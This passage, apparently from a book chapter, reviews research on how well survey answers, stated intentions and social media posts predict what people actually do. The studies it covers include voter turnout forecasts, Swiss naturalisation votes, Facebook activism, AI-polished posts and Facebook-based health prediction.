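In every election, people who said they would vote did so more often than people who said they wouldn't, so the forecasts contain some information. But they were less accurate than guessing that everyone would do what most people did, except in Wisconsin. In 2008, the people in the table were right about themselves 85.8% of the time, while assuming that all of them would vote was right 86.0% of the time. In New Jersey, they were right 52% of the time, while assuming that nobody would vote was right 59% of the time. In Wisconsin, the forecasts were right 80% of the time, compared with 78% for guessing the most common outcome.

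New Jersey was an especially hard case. The callers phoned Black and Hispanic citizens who had voted in 2008 but not in 2006, and they began by saying they wanted to encourage people to vote, which made "yes" the polite answer.

Some people said they would not vote and then did, which wanting to look good can't explain. Rogers and Aida suggest that some of them may have said no to get off the phone, and others to complain about politics. A campaign or a friend may also have talked some into voting later, in which case they would have answered honestly and then changed their minds.

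Past turnout predicted voting better than the forecasts did in all three elections. In New Jersey, 66% of those who had voted in the two previous general elections but said they would skip this one voted anyway. Among those who had voted in neither but said they would vote this time, 40% did. In Wisconsin, the callers first asked half of the respondents about an earlier election, in case people forget their own record when they look ahead. Four in five remembered correctly whether they had voted, but the reminder made no difference to the forecasts, which were correct for 80.4% of the reminded group and 80.3% of the others.

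*Unacquainted Callers Can Predict Which Citizens Will Vote*, by Rogers, reports two studies in which most people who said they would vote didn't, but campaign callers had some idea which ones wouldn't. Among people who said yes in the first study, those whom callers rated as certain to vote were twice as likely to do so as those rated unlikely. The second study traced the callers' success to nonverbal signs of doubt and deception, which are missing from a written "yes".

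### The Swiss citizenship votes

The best evidence that answers to hypothetical questions predict real choices comes from Switzerland. Until 2003, some towns there decided by secret ballot whether to give individual immigrants citizenship. Each voter received a leaflet with a short description of the applicant, including age, sex, origin, education, command of German and how well the person had integrated. Researchers usually can't tell what real voters knew about the options, but here they could read the leaflets.

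In *Validating vignette and conjoint survey experiments against real-world behavior*, Hainmueller, Hangartner and Yamamoto (2015) surveyed 1,979 citizens of the same towns in 2014. They kept only respondents aged 30 or over who said they had voted in such ballots. Each respondent decided on invented applicants in ten rounds. The researchers varied the applicants' characteristics at random so they could calculate how much each characteristic changed the chance of rejection and compare this with the real votes.

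Respondents saw the applicants in one of five formats. Some read a vignette, a short paragraph describing the person much as the leaflets did, while others saw the same facts in a table, which is called a conjoint design. Some respondents saw one applicant at a time and others saw two. One group that saw two applicants in a table had to choose between them, and the researchers also gave this forced choice to students and staff at a university in Zurich. The gaps below are differences, in percentage points, from the real votes across 21 effects.

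| Design | Average gap | Largest gap | Respondents who accepted everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two applicants, table | 2 | 9 | 56% |
| Two applicants, paragraphs | 3 | 15 | 63% |
| Two applicants, table, forced choice | 4 | 21 | not possible |
| One applicant, paragraph | 4 | 17 | 72% |
| One applicant, table | 5 | 19 | 70% |
| Forced choice, university sample | 7 | 28 | not possible |

In the real votes, origin mattered far more than anything else. Applicants from Turkey and the former Yugoslavia were 15 to 19 percentage points more likely to be rejected than similar applicants from the Netherlands. Responses to the paired table showed almost exactly the same penalty, even though one would expect people to hide discrimination by origin from a researcher. Responses to the single paragraph, which looked most like the leaflets, showed no clear effect of origin.

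Hainmueller and colleagues think the paired designs worked better because people paid more attention. Someone who accepts every applicant without reading the descriptions makes every characteristic look unimportant, and this happened most often when people saw one applicant at a time. People who saw pairs spent about 60% more time on the task but didn't complain more about its length.

The survey was good at showing what makes voters reject an applicant, but even the best design underestimated how often they do it. It predicted that 21% of the real applicants would be rejected, and 37% were.

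There are two reasons not to expect the same success with Dana's $20. First, the ballots were secret, so nobody could compare a respondent's answers with that respondent's own votes, and the answers were shown to be accurate only for the group. Second, voters had little more at stake in the real choice than in the hypothetical one. The result meant a great deal to the applicant, but a voter gave up no more by rejecting someone than by accepting them.

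### What people want in a partner

People have plenty of opinions about choosing a partner, but the choice itself is consequential, personal and hard to imitate in a survey. Dating advisers and many psychologists assume that people who say they want a funny partner will be happier with one. Earlier studies tended to support this when people judged their current partner, but not when they judged someone they were not involved with.

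Eastwick, Sparks and colleagues (2024), in *A Worldwide Test of the Predictive Validity of Ideal Partner Preference Matching*, tested the assumption on 10,358 people in 43 countries. Participants rated how desirable 35 traits were in an ideal partner. They then rated their actual partner on the same traits or, if single, the person they most wanted to be with, and reported how romantically interested they were in that person.

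People were more interested in partners who matched their ideals, but much of this effect came from traits that almost everyone wants and likes in a partner, such as loyalty and supportiveness. The standardised effect was 0.37, meaning that a match one standard deviation better went with interest 0.37 standard deviations higher. It fell to 0.19 when Eastwick and colleagues subtracted the average rating of each trait, leaving only what was distinctive about each person's ideals and partner. It fell to 0.11 when they also accounted for how closely the partner matched the average person's ideal. Matching that average ideal had an effect of 0.34, about three times the effect of matching the participant's own distinctive ideals.

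Stated preferences for single traits predicted judgments even less well. People who said they cared more than others about a trait gave it only slightly more weight when judging a real person. The average effect was 0.04, and the largest was 0.13, for religiousness.

Part of even this small match could come from people adjusting their ideals to the partner they already have. The researchers therefore asked a separate group of Americans about their ideals and followed up about three and a half months later. For the 189 who had been single and had since found a partner, the distinctive part of their earlier ideals had an effect of 0.24, the same as for people who had been with their partner all along. Among those who were still single, the effect on interest in the person they most wanted was 0.01. Ideals seem to predict something about a new relationship, but the near-zero effect among people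 still single is a reason not to rely on them.

Participants also misjudged which traits mattered most. "A good lover" ranked 12th of 35 traits in what they said they wanted, but first in how strongly it was associated with their interest in a real person. "Smells good" rose from 15th to fourth, while "a good listener" fell from fifth to 14th. Men said they cared more about looks than women did, and women said they cared more about a partner's earning potential, but neither difference appeared in their feelings about real people. Eastwick and colleagues call these associations revealed preferences, though they come from ratings rather than choices. Participants rated both the other person's traits and their own interest, so someone in love may have rated the partner highly on everything.

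### When a hypothetical answer is worth having

The strongest case is for asking people to compare options. Comparing two applicants improved the Swiss survey, and Murphy and colleagues found less bias when people chose between options than when they named a price. Choosing makes people consider what else they could have. However, the Swiss version that forced people to choose greatly exaggerated the importance of long residence, so forcing a choice isn't always better.

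People also predict their own behavior better when no answer is more flattering than another. Their forecasts go wrong most predictably for giving, cooperating and voting, where one answer is clearly more flattering. Privacy reduces this problem but doesn't remove it, because people can also want to think well of themselves.

People probably predict their choices better when the choice is familiar, but the evidence for this is weaker than it looks. An often-cited 1987 study found that what people said they would pay for strawberries, a familiar product, matched what they paid. Harrison and Rutström later reexamined the same data and concluded that the stated values were 58% higher on average. The Swiss respondents who had voted on citizenship did much better than the university sample, but the two groups differed in many other ways. In the American elections, people were most accurate when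 they forecast that they would do what they had done before, which may reflect habit more than self-knowledge.

Plans have less time to change when the date is near, as the research on condom use suggested, but people may still not follow through. The New Jersey callers called during the last five days before the election, and more than half of the people who said they would vote didn't.

"Would you give us $20 a month?" is therefore a poor question to ask Dana, even anonymously. Only one answer makes her look good, and the question includes no alternative and no date. The shelter might learn more by asking whether she would spend a spare $20 this Friday on the shelter, the food bank or dinner out. Her answer still wouldn't commit her to giving anything, but she would have to turn down the other options.

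## How a private view becomes a public post

Many people never post their views publicly, and those who do choose their subjects and have some idea of who will be reading. A forecaster who relies on posts therefore misses many people entirely and sees only some of the views of the rest. Surveys also include people who would never have raised the subject themselves, because researchers ask everyone who agrees to take part.

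### Who posts

About half of social media users post anything. *Passive social media use, AI companionship, and online side hustles* (2026), from the British communications regulator Ofcom, reports that 49% of adult users in the UK post, share or comment, down from 61% in 2024. Ofcom changed its survey method in between, so the size of the fall is uncertain. An even smaller group produces most of the posts. Pew Research Center found that about half of American adults on TikTok had never posted a video, and that the most active quarter had made 98% of the public videos.

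Most American social media users rarely or never posted about political or social issues in 2020. According to Pew Research Center's *70% of U.S. social media users never or rarely post or share*, 40% never did and another 30% rarely did as of that September. A differently worded poll had similar results five years later. In Verasight's *A majority of Americans don't discuss politics on social media*, 8% of 1,000 adults said they often had political discussions there, and 33% said they occasionally did.

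People who post about politics tend to feel more strongly than those who don't. Törnberg's *Shifts in U.S. Social Media Use, 2020–2024* (2025) used two large academic surveys in which Americans rated their feelings toward each party from 0 to 100. People whose two ratings were further apart posted about politics more often on both Facebook and Twitter (now X). Between 2020 and 2024, the partisan balance of posting on Twitter swung by about 50 percentage points, from heavily Democratic to slightly Republican, but in 2024 the site still had slightly more Democratic than Republican users. Many Democrats had kept reading but posted much less, so anyone who judged opinion by the tweets would have wrongly concluded that people had changed their minds, when the change was in who was posting.

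In *A Collective Field Experiment Disentangling Participation in Online Political Discussions*, Oswald, Schulz and Lorenz-Spreen tested whether payment would get silent people to speak. Over four weeks, 520 Americans discussed 20 political issues in private Reddit communities. Payment brought in more participants but left most of the inequality in how much people commented. People's descriptions of themselves gave some indication of what they would do in this study. According to idw, a German science news service, the most prolific participants tended to be men with a strong interest in politics who had described themselves as likely to comment online.

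Researchers who need both people's posts and a separate record of their views end up with a small fraction of their original sample. Joseph, Shugars and colleagues (2021), in *(Mis)alignment Between Stance Expressed in Social Media Data and Public Opinion Surveys*, used an American survey about Covid-19 with roughly 20,000 respondents in each wave. They asked respondents for their Twitter handles, and 14% gave one. Of the 15,160 handles that passed their checks, 52.4% had ever tweeted, so at most about 7% of respondents had any tweets to study.

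Some of the other 93% surely tweeted too but preferred not to be identified. People who give researchers their account name are probably comfortable with what they have posted, so their tweets may match their survey answers better than other people's would. Accuracy measured on this group may not carry over to more guarded users, and people who don't post have no text to predict from.

### What they post about

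Even active users post nothing about most subjects. Joseph and colleagues searched the accounts for tweets on four subjects that American news covered heavily in 2020 and early 2021.

| Accounts | Number | Share of valid handles |
|---|---|---|
| Had ever tweeted | 7,943 | 52% |
| Had tweeted about Donald Trump | 3,323 | 22% |
| Had tweeted about lockdowns | 2,668 | 18% |
| Had tweeted about masks | 1,816 | 12% |
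| Had tweeted about vaccines | 1,338 | 9% |

Since 14% of respondents gave a handle, the last row implies that the researchers could find a tweet about vaccines for about one respondent in 80. Nearly all respondents must have had some opinion on vaccination, and they would all soon have to decide whether to get vaccinated.

The number of tweets per person varies by subject even more than the number of people tweeting. Those who tweeted about Trump averaged 146 tweets, compared with 22 for vaccines and 10 for lockdowns. How much someone writes about a subject depends on how much it matters to them, how entertaining it is to argue about, and what is in the news. Most of the vaccine tweets in the sample were about people getting their injections, so they came after the decision a forecaster would have wanted to predict.

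This makes Dana's decision about the $20 much harder to predict, because it may depend on her rent, her debts and the other charities that have asked her for money, and people seldom post about these things.

### Writing for an audience

The sociologist Erving Goffman gave the classic account of how an audience changes what people express. In *The Presentation of Self in Everyday Life* (1959) he compared social life to theatre. People perform a role for whoever is present, and they relax backstage, where that audience can't see them. Goffman had watched hotel staff in Shetland behave one way in the dining room and another in the kitchen. These observations show that people adapt to their audience, but they don't measure how much. Adapting doesn't have to involve lying, since a waiter can be sincere both when he is polite in the dining room and when he is rude in the kitchen.

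The method depends on keeping audiences separate, which is difficult with a public account. Marwick and boyd (2011), in *I tweet honestly, I tweet passionately*, call the mixing of separate audiences context collapse. They asked Twitter users whom they imagined reading their tweets and received 226 replies from 181 people. Some pictured friends, some pictured fans, one pictured "a fellow nerd", and some said they wrote only for themselves. Nearly all were guessing, because anyone can read a public tweet and most users don't know who does. Marwick and boyd also note that people avoid many topics on Twitter because it is public.

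If Dana's employer, her mother and the neighbour who complains about barking may all read the same post, she is safest writing something none of them will mind. They are less likely to object to praise for a dog than to her opinion of the town's budget. The 181 people were volunteers who answered in a tweet or two, so we can't tell from their replies how common such caution is or whether it distorts what people write.

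People also differ in how much they adapt. In the 1970s the psychologist Mark Snyder called this trait self-monitoring and devised a questionnaire to measure it. *Quantifying generalized trust in individuals and counties using language* (Giorgi, Jones and colleagues, 2024) describes its 25 items as assessing how far people use cues from the situation to regulate how they present themselves. Professional actors scored higher than students, as one would expect. Snyder's early experiments also suggested that attitudes predict behaviour better in people with low scores, though later results were mixed. If he was right, an enthusiastic post is better evidence of what its writer will do when the writer has a low score, but a forecaster who has only the post usually doesn't know the writer's score.

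Social pressure can lead people to say things they don't believe. The economist Timur Kuran calls this preference falsification, and he used it to explain why the 1989 revolutions in Eastern Europe surprised almost everyone. Suppose that ten members of a club privately want its chairman gone. One will say so regardless, a second will speak up once one person has, a third once two have, and so on up to the tenth. A single complaint then brings out all ten. But if the second member needs to hear two complaints instead of one, nobody follows the first, and the chairman seems popular even though all ten still want a change. Nobody can observe private views directly, so much of the evidence for this theory comes from looking back after the pressure has lifted.

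Keeping quiet about an opinion is easier than lying about it. In the 1970s, the German pollster Elisabeth Noelle-Neumann proposed a "spiral of silence", in which people who believe they are outnumbered stay silent for fear of isolation, making their side look smaller than it is and silencing more of them. In one test, she asked people whether they would discuss a controversial issue with a stranger on a long train journey. The question was hypothetical, and later surveys have generally found only a weak link between feeling supported and being willing to speak.

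Some findings on social media fit the theory. Pew Research Center found that, among Americans who rarely or never post about politics, Republicans were more likely than Democrats to give fear of attack as a major reason. Democrats dominated political Twitter at the time. When Republicans became the more active posters there, Democrats posted less. But Democrats may have come to dislike the site after it changed owners, and the strongest partisans kept posting throughout.

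A spiral of silence depends on people misjudging what others think, and social media makes that easy. In *The Tip of the Iceberg*, Oswald and colleagues argue that readers mistake a small, very active minority for the public. *Americans overestimate how many social media users post harmful content* (Lee, Neumann and colleagues, 2025) documents this overestimate in three studies with 1,090 people.

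### Can readers see the real person?

In 2010 a group of German and American psychologists published a direct test of whether online profiles are mostly a performance. They recruited 236 people aged 17 to 22 who used Facebook or one of two similar German networks, and saved each person's profile before mentioning profiles to the participants, so that nobody could edit theirs first. Nine or ten students then rated each owner's personality from the profile.

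The researchers compared these impressions with the owner's actual personality and with the owner's account of the person they would ideally like to be. They assessed actual personality with questionnaires that the owners filled in and, in the American group, also with ratings by four friends. If profiles show an idealised self, the impressions should correlate with the ideal self even after allowing for actual personality. The table gives the across-person correlations.

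| Trait | Accuracy, all observers averaged | Accuracy, one observer | Pull toward the ideal self |
|---|---|---|---|
| Openness | 0.41 | 0.24 | 0.11 |
| Extraversion | 0.39 | 0.25 | 0.01 |
| Conscientiousness | 0.27 | 0.17 | −0.02 |
| Agreeableness | 0.22 | 0.11 | 0.08 |
| Neuroticism | 0.13 | 0.06 | 0.11 |

None of the figures in the last column differs significantly from zero, but accuracy is clearly above zero for every trait except neuroticism. The researchers thought people present themselves honestly because their friends also post on their profiles and would notice a false one.

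The result is good evidence that profiles are not fantasies, but people could still be flattering themselves a good deal. If all 236 people had made themselves look one point friendlier than they were, the table would be the same. And in the German group, the "actual" personality scores came entirely from the owners' own questionnaire answers, so someone who embellished both the profile and the questionnaire would count as accurate.

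These results are also consistent with Goffman's. An extravert's temperament shows in dozens of photographs and comments, which would take real effort to hide, while a single opinion can be hidden simply by not posting it. A profile can therefore give a fair idea of someone's temperament while omitting their view of the choice they are about to make.

The study did not look at choices, such as what people buy or whom they vote for. Its correlation of 0.41 accounts for only about 17% of the differences between people in openness. How well people's statements match their recorded actions is a separate question, and so is how much a computer can infer from the same material.

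### Tweets compared with survey answers

Joseph and colleagues wanted to know whether a tweet reveals its author's position on a particular issue. They sampled 1,372 tweets by 1,129 people, with roughly equal numbers of people who were for, against and neutral in the survey, and of people who tweeted a little, a moderate amount and a lot. Five of the researchers read the tweets without knowing the authors' survey answers. Two judged each tweet, and a third settled disagreements. When they compared these judgments with the survey, they left out tweets that either of the two had judged with no confidence at all.

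People who said in the survey that they opposed Trump, or that they supported masks or vaccines, almost always received the same label from readers of their tweets. Leaving neutral people aside, when readers labelled someone pro-Trump, anti-mask or anti-vaccine, the label matched the person's survey answer more than 90% of the time. The opposite labels were less reliable. About 30% of people labelled pro-mask or pro-vaccine had expressed opposition in the survey, and about 25% of those labelled anti-Trump had said they supported him.

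These percentages depend on the equal sampling, which makes an unpopular view easier to identify reliably than it would be in the population. Among all the respondents with valid handles, 43% were for vaccines and 14% against. If people who tweeted about vaccines were divided in the same way, the label "for vaccines" would be wrong about 12% of the time instead of 30%, because supporters would outnumber opponents. The label "against vaccines" would be wrong about 25% of the time instead of 10%.

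The readers recognised close to 0% of neutral people on all four subjects. Part of the reason is that the survey's neutral category was broad. It included everyone who was "somewhat likely" or "somewhat unlikely" to get vaccinated, which was 44% of respondents. But the readers also hardly ever saw a tweet that clearly expressed a middle position, and Joseph and colleagues suspect that people tweet after they have made up their minds. This matters for forecasting because undecided people's choices are the hardest to guess.

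Joseph and colleagues trace the mismatches to changes over time, differences in what tweets and surveys measure, and errors by respondents and readers. Changes over time clearly played a part, since most of the survey answers about masks date from May and June 2020 and most of the tweets from July onward, when masks had become a partisan issue. Some people who opposed vaccines early on later got vaccinated and tweeted about it.

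But changes of mind can't be the whole explanation. Many respondents took the survey more than once, and each person's answers matched each other much more often than they matched that person's tweets, even when the same amount of time had passed. Some of the remaining gap comes from tweets about a slightly different subject. A parent who complains about homeschooling may still support the lockdown that caused it, and 6.4% of the lockdown tweets mentioned homeschooling. The readers also often disagreed with each other about the lockdown tweets.

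When a tweet and a survey answer conflicted, the tweet usually looked more liberal. Twitter's users leaned left at the time, so some people may have tweeted what their followers wanted to hear, as Kuran would predict. But the same pattern would appear if acceptance of vaccines was growing, or if the tweets' readers assumed that a typical Twitter user was liberal, and the data can't distinguish between these explanations.

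Survey respondents reported whom they would vote for, how closely they followed the advice on masks and whether they had been vaccinated, but nobody checked their answers. A tweet that agrees with a survey answer therefore shows only that the person said the same thing to two audiences.

### When AI writes the post

A forecaster can no longer safely assume that the wording of a post is its author's own. In *AI writing on social media is associated with greater engagement and productivity*, Wu, Ng and colleagues (2026) ran a detector of AI writing on 995,629 LinkedIn posts. Authors got more reactions and comments on the posts in which they seemed to have used more AI, mainly because those posts were longer and contained fewer links. Over the months, authors' engagement rose and fell with their use of AI. These results don't prove that AI caused the difference, but they give people who want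 attention a reason to try it.

For the main study in *How AI writing assistance distorts perceptions of AI users and their opinions*, Röttger, Hackenburg and colleagues (2026) had 1,501 British adults each write paragraphs about three political proposals. An AI model then wrote its own version from the person's paragraph, a few bullet points or just a rating of agreement, and the person could edit it until it reflected their view. People edited the AI's version only 23% of the time, mostly with small changes, and preferred it to their own in 63% of cases.

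Other people then rated the paragraphs without knowing that AI was involved. On scales from 0 to 100, the AI versions made the same writers seem 4.5 points more extreme, 7.8 points more confident and slightly less angry. They also made writers seem more alike, and the standard deviation of the confidence ratings fell from 24.1 to 20.5. Predicting an individual's choice depends on differences between people, so the smaller differences may matter more than the average shift. Warning writers about the distortions had no reliable effect on how often they edited or chose the AI version.

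Röttger and colleagues measured distortion against what people had written themselves, which isn't quite the same as what they believed. A hesitant writer may hold a firm opinion and express it badly. In about half of the cases where writers preferred the AI's version, they said it reflected their opinion better. Still, most writers disliked the idea of AI making them seem more extreme, but many approved text that did.

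AI polishing can remove more of a message's tone than its content. Chen and Chen (2026), in *LLM Polishing as Dynamic Range Compression of Social Signals*, had small AI models polish messages that people had already rated for qualities such as hostility, and measured how well a trained program could still recover the ratings. After Llama-3.1-8B rewrote the messages, the program's ability to rank them by hostility fell to 42% of its original level, while it identified their topics almost as well as before. Retraining the program on polished text recovered only 39% of what it had lost, because mild and furious messages had become nearly identical. The damage depends on the model, though, as Qwen3-14B changed fewer words and preserved almost everything.

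Dana's polished post would still show that she supports the shelter, but perhaps not that she is furious with the council, and anger might be what moves her to give. *Voice Under Revision* (2026) found that when three leading AI models rewrote 300 personal stories, they used fewer first-person words and fewer words that link causes to effects. Asking the models to preserve the writer's voice did not help much in keeping the features they tended to remove. A sentence like "I'm giving $20 because they saved my dog" contains a commitment and a reason, but could easily become a general remark about the value of animal shelters.

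People who carefully edit an AI draft recover some of their own style, but less than they think. Baumler, Bao and colleagues (2026), in *Can You Make It Sound Like You?*, asked 81 people to rework AI drafts of personal texts such as wedding vows and apologies. They used a program to compare writing styles. Editing moved the drafts toward each person's own style, but the edited texts were still closer to the AI's style than to the person's unaided writing. They were also closer to other people's edited drafts than to that unaided writing. Participants still felt that the edited texts represented them about as well as what they had written alone.

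A forecaster could avoid the problem by using only posts from before late 2022, when ChatGPT came out. But those posts are now at least four years old, and Dana may not have known the shelter then.

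## Public statements checked against what people did

Suppose Dana posts, "Payday can't come soon enough! At least the dogs got their walk. Please, everyone, support your local shelter." She is urging people to support the shelter, but she has also revealed that she is short of money, probably without thinking about what that suggests about her own donation. A forecaster who relies on her appeal for the shelter will expect her to give $20 a month, while one who notices the remark about payday may not.

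Declarations and unintended signals are unreliable for different reasons. A declaration is easy to understand, but it is also easy to make, and the author chooses it with readers in mind. Authors have less control over what their words reveal about their circumstances and habits, because they don't know which words matter. Forecasters don't know either until they have compared many people's words with what those people did. The same sentence can be both a declaration and a signal. Someone who writes "I was so drunk last night" is describing last night, but also unintentionally giving evidence about whether they will drink next Friday.

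Checking either of them properly requires a record that the person making the statement didn't write. The comparison of tweets with survey answers had no such record, but other researchers have linked public words or gestures to donation ledgers, voter files, medical records and loan accounts.

### A million members and very few donors

Joining a Facebook group is one of the simplest ways to declare support for a cause. *The Structure of Online Activism* (Lewis, Gray and Meierhenrich, 2014) uses the complete records of one of the largest such groups, Save Darfur, which campaigned against the mass killings in Darfur, in western Sudan. The group ran on Causes, an application that let Facebook users join a campaign, invite friends and donate. Between May 2007 and January 2010 it gained 1,174,612 members, who gave $90,776 in total, an average of less than 8 cents each.

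The researchers calculated rates only for the 1,085,463 people who had joined at least 300 days before the records ended, because newer members had had little time to act. Of these, 72.19% never recruited anyone and 99.76% never donated through the platform. About 2,600 people did donate, nearly all of them only once.

Joining the group may still predict who gives, even though few members did. That depends on how often people who didn't join gave, and Lewis and colleagues confirmed in a reply to a critic that they had no data on Facebook users outside the group. Members were 24 times as likely to give as outsiders if one in 10,000 outsiders gave money for Darfur, but no more likely if 24 in 10,000 did. The first possibility is much easier to believe, but the study's data can't confirm it. Even if it is right, a fundraiser would have to contact more than 400 members to find one donor.

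Members' behaviour after joining was more informative. About 0.5% of those who recruited somebody donated, nearly four times the 0.13% rate among those who didn't, though almost all recruiters still gave nothing. Recruiting takes more effort than joining, so this fits the idea that people reveal more about an attitude by doing something harder. The odds of donating were about 3.6 times as high for people who had joined without an invitation as for people recruited by a friend. Among recruits, the odds were about seven times as high if the recruiter had also donated, perhaps because donors influence their friends or because people with money to give know each other.

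Lewis and colleagues concluded that Facebook had created an illusion of activism. They pointed out that typically 2% to 8% of people who receive a mailed appeal donate. This comparison is somewhat unfair to Facebook, because in one of the two mail experiments they cite, Karlan and List wrote to people who had given to the charity before. Mail recipients also get a direct request for money, which joining a group does not involve.

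The records also include only gifts made through Causes. In the published discussion of the paper, Bridgit Evans, who had worked in the Save Darfur movement, wrote that campaigners knew people didn't trust Facebook with donations. The campaign raised more than $1 million by direct mail in the 2008 fiscal year, and some of that money may have come from group members. The researchers replied that someone unwilling to give a single dollar online was unlikely to be doing much elsewhere. Their reply is plausible, but they had no records of what members did elsewhere.

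In the same discussion, the sociologist Zeynep Tufekci raised the separate problem that members may not have seen how a donation would save anyone in Darfur. Someone can sincerely oppose a genocide, join a group to say so, and still think that the money would be wasted. Ajzen and Fishbein's principle of compatibility predicts a weak link between statement and behavior in such a case, because members declared their support for a cause and the record shows whether they gave money.

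### When a gesture replaces a donation

A public gesture might also change what people do afterwards. Joining the shelter's group where her friends can see it might make Dana less willing to donate privately, because she has already shown them that she cares and a donation nobody sees adds nothing to her reputation. Or joining might remind her of her values and make her more willing to give. Kristofferson, White and Peloza tested these possibilities in *The Nature of Slacktivism* (2014). Slacktivism is a mocking name for support that stops at a token gesture.

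In one experiment, researchers gave people a poppy in the days before Remembrance Day, when Canadians wear one to honour dead soldiers. Some people wore it where others could see it, and some received it in an envelope. When a collector asked them all for a donation to veterans a little later, those who had received it in an envelope gave more. Brayden King described another experiment, which used Facebook groups, in a comment on the paper by Lewis and colleagues. People who joined a group publicly were less likely to agree to stuff envelopes for the campaign than people who joined privately. The difference disappeared when the researchers encouraged people to think about how the cause matched their own values.

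Because the researchers decided who would make a public gesture, the results can't be explained by public supporters already being shallower people. But this also makes the results less useful for forecasting, because in ordinary life people choose whether to join a group, and those who join probably care more on average than those who don't. Dana, who supported the shelter publicly, could be more likely to donate than a neighbour who has never mentioned it, yet less likely than if she had supported it quietly. Also, agreeing to stuff envelopes is only a promise, though a poppy wearer who puts coins in a tin has actually given money.

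These findings are compatible with the evidence that explicit commitments help people carry out their plans, because a commitment creates a different incentive. Someone who joins a group has already done what they set out to do in public, but someone who writes "I'm setting up $20 a month on Friday" will look unreliable if a friend asks about it on Saturday and they haven't done it.

### Clicking "I Voted"

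Turnout records, which show who voted but not for whom, allow a similar check on people who say publicly that they voted. On the day of the 2010 congressional elections, Facebook showed about 60 million adults a message with a link to polling places, a button marked "I Voted", and the faces of up to six friends who had already clicked the button. Of two other groups of about 600,000 people each, one saw the message without the faces and the other saw no message. Bond, Fariss and colleagues (2012), in *A 61-million-person experiment in social influence and political mobilization*, compared the clicks with official records for 6.3 million users.

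The faces raised the share of users who clicked from 17.96% to 20.04%, but they raised recorded turnout by only 0.39 percentage points. If the people in the voting records were typical, at least four in five of the extra clicks came from people whose voting hadn't changed. Many of them may have voted and decided to say so. Bond and colleagues treated the click as a measure of self-expression, because it depends partly on wanting others to see you as a voter.

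They also estimated how people responded when the message went to one of their friends. The table gives the effects in percentage points.

| Who saw the message with faces | Effect on the user's clicking | Effect on the user's recorded voting |
|---|---|---|
| The user | 2.08 | 0.39 |
| One ordinary friend | 0.011 | No clear effect |
| One close friend | 0.099 | 0.224 |

Close friends, identified by how often they interacted with a user on the site, affected both what the user said and what the user did, while ordinary friends affected only what the user said. A wide circle of acquaintances, who make up most of the audience for an ordinary post, can therefore change a person's public statements without changing their behaviour. All the effects on voting were small. *Social influence and political mobilization* (Jones, Bond and colleagues, 2017) reports a repeat of the experiment at the 2012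 presidential election, in which recorded turnout rose by 0.24 points.

None of these figures shows how often people who clicked the button had actually voted. KPBS's *Facebook Voting Button Increased 2010 Turnout, UCSD Study Finds* reported that, according to the records, many people who clicked it had not voted, but gave no number. Any number would need careful interpretation because the researchers' matching method never linked one person directly to one record. Jones, Bond and colleagues (2013), in *Yahtzee*, devised the method because Facebook wanted to keep individuals' votes private.

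The method used names and birth dates to sort the people in a state's voter file into random groups of about five, and counted the voters in each group. Facebook sorted its own users by the same rule and gave each user the count for the matching group. A user who had voted always added one to the count, so if turnout was 50%, the count would average 3 for someone who voted, 2 for a registered person who didn't, and 2.5 for someone missing from the file. A single count revealed almost nothing about a user, but after 65 to 125 rounds of sorting, depending on the state, the averages were usually far enough apart to classify people with about 95% accuracy.

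An accuracy of 95% is good enough for comparing large groups, but the errors can make honest people appear to be lying. Suppose that 50 of 1,000 people classified as non-voters actually voted, and that 30% of voters click the button compared with 2% of non-voters. The 50 voters would produce 15 clicks and the 950 real non-voters would produce 19, so nearly half of the 34 apparently false claims would be true.

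Ordinary voter records raise a similar problem. Pew Research Center found that 27% of renters said they had voted but had no record of voting, compared with 13% of homeowners. Renters move more often, so their records are harder to keep up to date, and some of the missing votes were probably real. A study that counts every missing record as a lie will underestimate how well people's words match their actions, especially among young people and those who move often.

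Expecting to be asked about their actions can also bring what people say and do closer together. In an experiment that the research centre J-PAL describes, campaigners told some people before an election to expect a question afterwards about whether they had voted. Turnout rose modestly. The researchers concluded that people greatly dislike admitting that they didn't vote and also dislike lying about it, and they can avoid both only by voting.

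### Politicians on the record

Politicians' words are easier to check than most people's, because both their positions and their votes are public. In the 1990s the American organisation Project Vote Smart sent candidates for Congress a questionnaire about policy and published the answers. *The Effects of Party and Preferences on Congressional Roll-Call Voting* (Ansolabehere, Snyder and Stewart, 2001) compared the answers with how the winners later voted. The answers helped predict the votes, but Republicans and Democrats who had given similar answers still tended to vote differently.

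Candidates make their declarations under conditions close to the best for a public statement to predict a choice. A candidate who says she will oppose a tax cut will probably have to vote on one, whereas someone who pledges a donation can quietly not give. If the candidate breaks her word, her next opponent will put it in an advertisement. Even so, predicting candidates' later votes required knowing about pressure from their colleagues as well as what they had said. Dana's neighbours are unlikely to check her bank statement, so the success of politicians' declarations is a poor guide to how well hers predict what she will do. Some candidates also declined to fill in the questionnaire, and they may have been the ones who wanted to keep their options open.

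### Facebook posts and medical records

Merchant, Asch and colleagues (2019), in *Evaluating the predictability of medical conditions from social media posts*, tried to find information about people's health, such as their risk of diabetes, in Facebook posts, though few people post to share it. Patients at a health system in Philadelphia agreed to share their posts and medical records, and 999 of them had written at least 500 words. Those 999 patients wrote about 20 million words in 949,530 status updates.

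Merchant and colleagues turned each patient's writing into 700 numbers. A program grouped words that tend to occur together, such as *pain*, *crying* and *tears*, into 200 topics, and 200 of the numbers measured how much the patient used each topic. The other 500 measured the use of particular words and pairs of words. The researchers then built three models for each of 21 categories of diagnosis: one from the language, one from age, sex and race, and one from both. They tested each model on patients left out of its training data.

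The accuracy measure was the AUC ("area under the curve"), which is the chance that a model gives a higher risk to a randomly chosen person with the condition than to one without it. Guessing scores 0.5 and perfect ranking scores 1. Adding language to demographics improved the predictions for 18 of the 21 categories, and language alone did better than demographics alone for 10. The categories where language helped most included pregnancy (0.79, among women), diabetes (0.74), anxiety (0.66) and depression (0.64). For comparison, body-mass index predicted diabetes in the same patients with a score of 0.64.

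A score of 0.74 is far too low to identify reliably who has diabetes. The sample included 49 people with the diagnosis. If the scores of people with and without it follow bell curves of equal width, the 100 patients with the highest scores would include about 16 of those 49, more than three times as many as 100 patients chosen at random. This could help a clinic decide whom to screen, though about 84 of the 100 would not have diabetes.

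Some of the words linked to a diagnosis were close to direct reports of the condition, such as *drink*, *drunk* and *bottle* for alcohol abuse. Others had no obvious connection with it. The quarter of patients who most used a topic containing *god*, *family* and *pray* were 15 times as likely to have diabetes as the quarter who used it least. There were so few diabetics that this multiple is very uncertain, and the data were compatible with one as low as about three. Income, diet, or the community a person belongs to could explain this link by affecting both language and diabetes risk, and the demographic model included none of these.

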